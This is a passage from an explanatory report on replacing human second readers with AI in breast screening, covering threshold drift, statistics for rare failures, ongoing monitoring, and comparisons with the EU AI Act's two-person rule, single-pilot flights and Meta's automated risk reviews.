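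Neither study was randomised, so differences between facilities or patients may explain part of the results. The studies are also only a rough guide to today's systems, because the older programs looked for features that engineers had specified and produced many false marks, which readers learned to dismiss. Current systems learn from large collections of mammograms and are accurate enough to serve as independent readers. They also have evidence from MASAI, whereas the older software came into wide use without a randomised trial of that kind.

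Current systems, like the older software, can perform differently in routine use than in a study. The radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study may have searched less carefully where the software had marked nothing, as the readers in Taib and colleagues' study seem to have done. Kelly and colleagues cite the older software as a warning that blind spots can go unnoticed. MASAI makes it less likely that current systems will disappoint in the same way, but only in services that use them as the trial did.

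### Thresholds, machines and versions

Unchanged software can perform differently on new images. Kelly and colleagues found this when they ran Google's software silently at two London screening services in late 2023 and early 2024. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016. It flagged far more women than expected, so they raised the threshold after about two weeks.

| | Software, first threshold | First reader, same period | Software, new threshold | First reader, same period |
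|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The software could still separate cancers from healthy cases about as well as before, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer suited them. Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes, including newer X-ray machines and human readers who had become more cautious about calling women back. They also note that cancer was more common among the women screened after the reset, which makes the two periods harder to compare.

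Earlier data from five screening services show that the rate at which the software flags women can vary with the machine. It flagged 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those screened on an older one. The newer model accounted for only about 6% of the images from the two models, so the combined rate would have been 6.6%, close to the older model's rate. If a service had tracked each model separately, it would have seen about 55 flags among 500 women screened on the newer model, compared with the 32 expected at the older model's rate. It therefore makes sense to monitor results by machine as well as overall.

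Raising the threshold can only lower the software's sensitivity or leave it the same, so a service can no longer rely on the exact sensitivity measured in the original study. The service can see at once whether the call-back rate has returned to normal, but may have to wait three years to learn how many more cancers it missed.

Manufacturers also update their software. In the United States, they need a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in December 2022, they can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan in advance, which lists the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

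In the European Union, changes to a certified device that could affect its safety or performance need approval from a notified body, an organisation that certifies medical devices. In June 2025, Great Britain tightened its rules on how manufacturers monitor devices already in use. Both sets of rules apply to manufacturers, but a hospital can change the software's performance just by buying a new X-ray machine. The hospital therefore needs its own checks, including after changes that no regulator has to approve.

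The version problem also affects EDITH, because manufacturers will probably have replaced the versions it tested by the time its interval cancer results arrive. Those results will apply to the new versions only if somebody has compared the new versions with the old ones.

### What a clean record can rule out

A serious fault may also have been there all along but be too rare to have appeared in the trial. If a given kind of failure has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

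(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a particular failure never occurs in 55,000 cases, roughly the size of ScreenTrustCAD, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases to get an approximate 95% upper limit. At 2.1 million screens a year, that rate would mean about 115 failures annually in Britain's programme.

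The right n is often much smaller than the number of women screened. If a fault only does harm when a woman has cancer, n is the number of cancers. ScreenTrustCAD had 269, and even if none of them had been lost to a particular fault, the fault could still affect about 1% of cancers. If a fault affects a whole centre at once, for example because of the way its computers compress images, n is the number of centres. If four AI systems share EDITH's 30 or so centres equally, each will run at seven or eight. With no such fault at any of them, an exact calculation would still allow it at about a third of centres elsewhere. (The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers.)

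Faults in software are also more concentrated than human errors. Suppose a programme has 500 second readers, each with a 1% chance per year of missing many cancers. About five readers will do so in a typical year. If one AI system with the same 1% chance replaces all 500, it will work well in most years, but when it fails, the fault will affect every woman whose images it reads. The average harm is the same in both cases, but human failures are easier to spot because a manager can compare each reader with colleagues who read images from similar women.

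A widespread failure can last a long time. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how well the model worked overall.

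A screening programme can limit the damage by using more than one AI system, as EDITH does, and by introducing an update at a few centres first. If results worsen only at those centres, the update is the likely cause. Neither precaution helps much if all the systems have the same weakness.

### Monitoring without a second reader

Ordinary double reading allows constant comparison between readers. If one reader starts to miss cancers that colleagues find, the service can see this in its records within months. Replacing the second reader with software ends these comparisons for most women. The service can still count how many of the cancers found by the first reader the software also flagged, which would reveal a large fall in the software's sensitivity. It can't count the cancers that both missed, which a second person might have caught, until they turn up as interval cancers or at the next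 screen.

The overall detection rate is another warning sign, but a slow one. If a programme normally finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women and the rate falls by a tenth, it would need results from about 95,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The two London services in Kelly and colleagues' silent test would together take about a year and a half to screen that many women, while the whole NHS programme would take less than three weeks. Monitoring for missed cancers therefore has to be national, although local monitoring is quick enough for call-back rates. Even a national fall would not show whether the software, the readers or the population had changed.

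Statistical drift tests look for changes before the outcomes are known. The simplest compare the software's latest scores with its earlier ones. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a more ambitious test that estimates whether accuracy has fallen on new data without right answers:

1. On cases with known answers, learn how features of the model's output, such as its confidence, relate to whether it is right.
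2. Use that relationship to estimate the probability that the model is right on each new case.
3. Compare the average with that on the original test data, using a non-inferiority test with a margin chosen in advance.

The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", so a model isn't treated as suitable without evidence. On a set of satellite images, the method detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points. But the method depends on the relationship from the first step still holding on new data, which Pouget and colleagues say users generally can't assume. For example, a new X-ray machine might produce images on which the software gives wrong answers with high confidence.

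The method also has a problem in breast screening, because it tracks overall accuracy. If 8 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, software that began to miss every cancer would lose less than 1 percentage point of accuracy and could still pass a test with a 3-point margin. Drift tests can show that something has changed, but finding out whether the software is missing more cancers still requires people and later diagnoses.

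The most direct remedy is to keep double reading for a random sample of women. In ScreenTrustCAD, the second radiologist found about one cancer per 7,000 women that the first radiologist and the software had not flagged. If the NHS had the same rate and kept a second reader for 5% of screens, about 105,000 a year, that reader would find about 15 such cancers a year. A rise to 30 would usually stand out from chance variation. The programme would still avoid 95% of second readings. With the same 5% sample, a single service with 25,000 screens a year would find, on average, only one such cancer every five or six years, so services would have to pool their results.

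The first reader should not know which sampled cases will get a second human reading, because he or she may read those more carefully. The second human reader should decide before seeing either the first reader's opinion or the software's output. A programme could take larger samples after an update or from a new machine, as long as it weights the results to match the whole population. Regular sampling would also keep some second readers in practice.

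EDITH is meant to produce a fuller surveillance method for national use. Its ISRCTN entry lists this as an objective but does not describe how the method will work. The trial will collect much of the data this method needs, including failure rates, accuracy by AI supplier and type of X-ray machine, and readers' performance at different thresholds. But recruitment to the control arm is due to end in November 2028, so a national rollout would have no human comparison unless the method includes continued double reading for some women.

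Services should also decide in advance what result would make them act. Kelly and colleagues aimed to keep the software's call-back rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number. Those limits control false alarms and workload, but a programme that has replaced its second readers also needs a similar limit on missed cancers, and enough trained people to restore double reading if the software exceeds it.

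## What a human check does besides finding errors

Suppose a screening service has good evidence that its AI pathway misses no more cancers than two readers and an arbitrator would, and a reliable way of noticing if that changes. The service might then reason as follows:

1. The AI pathway finds as many errors as the human pathway.
2. The second check existed to find errors.
3. Therefore, the service loses nothing by giving the second check to an AI system.

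Accuracy studies measure only how many errors a check finds. Concluding that an AI system can replace the human checker also requires that the checker did nothing else worth keeping. The original reason for introducing the check doesn't establish that. For example, a screening trial that counts only cancers and call-backs will give the same result whether or not the second reader did other useful things.

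### Seven other functions

A human checker can notice problems outside the question they were asked to answer. For example, a systematic reviewer deciding whether a trial is eligible might see that its results table is identical to one in a different trial, so one of the two papers may contain invented data. Software could correctly label the trial "eligible" without flagging the duplicate table.

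Refusing a single decision is different from stopping the process that produces the decisions, and the EU AI Act treats the two as separate powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to override or reverse a particular output, and also to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. If software in routine use began to flag far too many women, as Google's did in the silent test in London, an arbitrator could dismiss the flags one at a time, but only someone with more authority could switch the software off or change its threshold.

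Somebody also has to answer for the decision, by explaining it afterwards and accepting the consequences if it was careless. If two readers clear a woman who had an obvious cancer, the hospital can ask both for an explanation, retrain them or take them off screening. If software did the second reading, the hospital can replace it, but the first reader, the hospital or the manufacturer has to explain the decision.

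An affected person can contest the reasons for a decision if those reasons are specific enough to disprove. Someone whom a face-recognition system has identified as a thief has little way to dispute a match score of 0.93. If a staff member explains that the system matched them to a photograph taken in Leeds on Tuesday afternoon, they can produce a timesheet showing that they were working in Bristol at the time.

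Reporting a pattern upwards means telling somebody who can change the process that several cases have the same cause. For example, a second reader might notice that mammograms from one mobile unit are often slightly blurred. The women screened there may all have received the right result, so the accuracy figures would look fine, but a manager who hears about the blurring can have the machine repaired before the blurring hides a cancer.

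Checkers also use real cases to develop their successors' judgement. A radiologist who rereads a trainee's scan can point out what the trainee missed and explain why it matters. In the Stockholm study of brain haemorrhages, the on-call doctor, usually a trainee, would have done about as well with the best AI system as with the radiologist, but that comparison can't show which arrangement would produce better radiologists.

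One remaining person may be able to perform many of these functions alone. So what a service loses depends on which functions need a second person and whether the second person was actually performing them.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people by their faces or other physical features without their active involvement. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

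*Recital 73*, in the Act's preamble, justifies the two-person rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. Because that reason concerns errors, a developer could also use it to argue for replacing one of the two people with a second AI system, which might share fewer of the remaining person's errors than a colleague would.

Such a system would still not satisfy the rule, which requires two "natural persons" and makes no exception for accurate software. The requirement for authority also goes beyond accuracy, because someone can recognise a false match but lack the power to stop a colleague from acting on it.

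The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match can do great harm there. The European Commission's examples also exclude a face-recognition gate that keeps banned people out of a stadium, because people step up to the gate, so the identification isn't remote.

EU legislators have postponed the requirements for this class of system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Article 14(5) is good evidence of what legislators want from a human check, but there is no experience yet of what the two people it requires will contribute.

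### The second pilot

European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in jets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, with more automation to compensate. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this proposal for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

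The researchers asked whether the arrangement would be as safe overall as two pilots flying together, a much broader question than whether automation can catch the same mistakes. They compared the two in 25 scenarios, from routine radio calls to engine failure, using earlier research, industry interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

A narrower study might have reached a more favourable answer. In one simulator experiment, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period of solo flying. However, the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Other parts of the role were harder to replace:

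| What the second pilot does | Possible substitute | What Rutten and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or drowsy | Sensors, a signal the pilot must answer, or visits by cabin crew | No single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation, and cabin crew may notice too late |
| Checks decisions | An aircraft system, or the pilot's own second look | A system might check some predictable tasks, but not every task and decision |
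| Helps in an emergency | Automation while the resting pilot wakes up | Impairment after sleep can last up to 35 minutes |
| Takes over during a toilet break | Waking the resting pilot early | Healthy pilots need a break about every two hours, and solo periods would last 2 to 2.5 hours |

A person can notice problems nobody asked them to look for, such as a colleague's illness. A co-pilot may see sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical input, and ask the other pilot about it. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment on simulated subtle incapacitation, in which the other pilot took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 1.5 minutes. They conclude that a monitoring system would need to perform about as well.

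The simulator also produced an example of an ordinary second check. A pilot alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. A single incident can't show how often two pilots would avoid such a mistake.

Rutten and colleagues conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not prove that one pilot is less safe, just as a failed non-inferiority test does not prove inferiority. The researchers could not judge how well some of the planned systems would compensate for the missing pilot, because manufacturers had not given them the details. EASA also limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs. The pilots' federation IFALPA, which has an interest in keeping two pilots, goes further and argues that automation cannot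 replace the second pilot without compromising safety.

EASA wants manufacturers to prove the benefit of new cockpit technology on normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. This resembles ScreenTrustCAD, in which the software read alongside two radiologists. Testing with two pilots is a safe way to learn about the technology, but it can't show how one pilot behaves during two hours alone. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during solo periods, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

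### Risk reviews at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews new features for privacy and safety risks before releasing them. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, an article for the American broadcaster NPR, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. They drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees.

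Previously, risk assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users. Now the product team usually fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then verifies for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default.

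Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But Allyn and Bond reported that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as risks to young people and AI safety.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account more directly in an interview covered in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said that AI "is not making risk decisions at Meta". According to Sherman, people write rules in advance for questions that don't need much discussion, software applies those rules, and people handle any issue that the software flags or the rules don't cover. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

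The two accounts can both be true, because people can write every rule and still not look at most of the projects the software applies them to. Written rules may also be more consistent than tired reviewers, which is an advantage if the rules cover the case.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported that the company made the cuts because, it said, technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported that the cuts affected more than 100 people.

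Five months later, Meta published a fuller account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026). Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that AI usually does a first pass while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on the most difficult cases. Protti also says the programme finds risks earlier and produces "dramatically better outcomes". The article gives no error rates, audit results or comparison with human reviewers, so outsiders can't check those claims. It also doesn't say whether an expert checks every review or only some.

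The audits could provide useful evidence if Meta published them. Protti says the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Suppose it conducts 20,000 and automates 18,000 of them. If independent auditors examined a random 1,000 automated decisions and found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 54 a year.

Even excellent audit results would not cover the change in who can block a launch. Outside assessors at Meta used to have to approve a launch, but now the product team usually decides whether to ask for a manual review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch and that most of their members are not privacy experts. Such a team might receive a correct list of risks and still decide too easily that it had dealt with them.

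### What EDITH leaves in human hands

Britain's EDITH trial does not go nearly as far. The software can't clear a woman or call her back on its own in any arm. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry and the May 2026 information sheet both state that at least two human experts make the final decisions about cancer detection in every arm, but that can be true only of cases that go to arbitration.

EDITH tests removing a second human reading from most cases, while people keep authority over the result. Even an excellent result in the replacement arm would not support letting software make the decision alone. Its secondary outcomes cover some of what readers do besides finding cancer, including their behaviour and the detection of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). The trial lists no outcome for how often readers report a wider problem or stop a faulty process.

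### When the human check is only nominal

A sceptic could argue that human checkers rarely do this other work. In the NHS timings used for the London study, a single reading took 25 seconds, which leaves little time to consider anything except whether there are signs of cancer. Some second readers can also see the first reader's decision, so their readings are not independent, and the second readings in the Stockholm study probably weren't either.

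The two pilots on a flight don't always watch each other. In the survey that Rutten and colleagues report, many respondents said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit, had seen a colleague do so or had regularly performed worse because of fatigue. Under European guidance, one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. A fair comparison would therefore use two-pilot flights as airlines operate them, including those with a fatigued pilot.

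The law may also permit nominal checks. *Recital 73* says that the system's operator can be one of the two people who verify a biometric match, and that an automatic record of their separate verifications could be sufficient. That record would be the same whether they studied the images or clicked "confirm" after a glance. They may be especially likely to only glance if automation bias leads them to trust the match.

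If the second person does little besides find errors, little is lost by replacing them with an AI system that finds as many, and the change may free time for the other functions. In the London study, replacing the second reader would have saved about 250 hours across 45,602 women, after allowing for extra arbitration. A service could spend some of that time checking image quality or teaching new readers, which might do more good than hoping a hurried second reader will do these things unprompted.

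A second person's check may be only nominal, which is a strong reason to measure what that person does before counting it as a benefit of the human pathway. The evidence for nominal checks is mainly self-reports, indirect signs and rules that would allow carelessness, so it doesn't show how common they are. Krieger's experience also suggests that replacing a nominal check can produce another one. He told NPR that some self-assessments of the kind Meta's product teams now do had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

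An assessor's power to block a launch can be useful even if the assessor seldom uses it. A product team that knows about this power may fix problems beforehand, leaving the assessor little to refuse. If an organisation removed the assessor because of a low refusal rate, teams might stop fixing the problems.

### Testing the other functions

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing human oversight under the EU AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained and that a stop button exists. A researcher can run an experiment to observe whether people detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

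Checklists are cheap but can approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments are expensive, their results may not apply elsewhere, and an organisation may have to repeat them when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. An organisation that is about to remove a second person should run one in any case, because a nominal check would pass most checklists. Several of the functions suit this kind of test:

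| Function | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem nobody asked about | Plant a fault outside the checker's task | Share of planted faults that somebody reports |
| Refusing | Mix known wrong outputs into ordinary work | Share of wrong outputs overruled, and share of right ones |
| Stopping | Simulate a fault that affects every case | Time until somebody halts the process, and cases handled by then |
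| Reporting a pattern | Plant several faults with one cause | Share of tests in which somebody reports the cause |
| Training successors | Test new staff without help after a year or two | Their sensitivity and specificity |

Airports already use planted faults to test baggage screeners. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, and the system records whether the screener reports it. Finding weapons is the screener's main task, but the same method can test whether people notice other kinds of fault. An airport could plant an image that shows the wrong bag, and a breast screening service could pair a mammogram with another woman's earlier images. Whoever runs the test must remove each planted case before it can affect a real decision.

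Researchers should plant the same faults in both pathways and compare the results with a non-inferiority test. If each pathway gets its own 100 faults and people report 60% of them in both, the 95% interval for the difference would extend nearly 14 percentage points either side of zero. With 400 faults each, it would extend about 7 points. Services may have to pool their results, because planting many faults in one place would put the staff on alert. However large the sample, the method can't cover problems that nobody has imagined, because nobody can plant them.

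Override rates are easy to collect but easy to misread, because they don't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 50 answers, a rate of 5%. One reviewer reverses 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which leaves 20 mistakes. The other reverses 5 wrong answers and 45 right ones, which leaves 90. An organisation therefore needs to find out which overrides were correct, either by planting errors or by having an expert review a random sample. For escalation rates, which measure how often staff refer a problem to someone more senior, it also needs to count how many referrals were justified and how many led to a change.

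Researchers measuring how long it takes to stop a faulty process should count from when the fault begins. They should record separately when somebody first notices the fault and when somebody with the authority to halt the process does so, because slow detection and slow authorization need different remedies. In the silent test in London, the team reset the software's threshold after about two weeks. In that time, a service that screens 25,000 women a year would read the mammograms of about 960 women.

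Researchers have to measure the human pathway first, while two people still read each mammogram. One opportunity is the set-up phase of the EDITH trial. The University of Warwick's May 2026 information sheet describes a short period at each centre when two experts read the mammograms as usual and the AI may analyse them too.

### Questions that no accuracy margin settles

Even if an AI pathway passed all of these tests, it could still be unclear who is accountable for its decisions. A service can measure how quickly it replies to complaints and how many of its explanations are specific enough to challenge, but those figures don't show who should be liable for a missed cancer or whether a person has a right to hear reasons from a human. Legislators, courts and professional regulators have to decide these questions. The service should know the answers before it removes the second reader, so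 that the remaining reader doesn't become responsible by default for software that he or she could not inspect.

Evidence about accuracy can still influence the law. If the two people who verify biometric matches rarely caught a mistake and caused long delays, legislators would have a reason to relax the rule requiring them. But a developer can't relax it by running a successful trial. Meta is in a similar position. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that the company's agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, requires privacy reviews of its products. Whether a largely automated review satisfies that agreement is a legal question that a low error rate alone would not settle.

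Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that a system can't satisfy all of them at once. Researchers who want to test whether an overseer catches unfair decisions must therefore choose a definition first, and people who lose out under it may reasonably object to that choice.

Public acceptance is easier to measure, but it doesn't settle what a service may do. Women in EDITH can opt out of having AI read their mammograms, and the researchers will record how many do, along with any reasons they give. If very few opt out, that will show that most women were willing to take part while they had a choice, but not that a screening service may later take the choice away.
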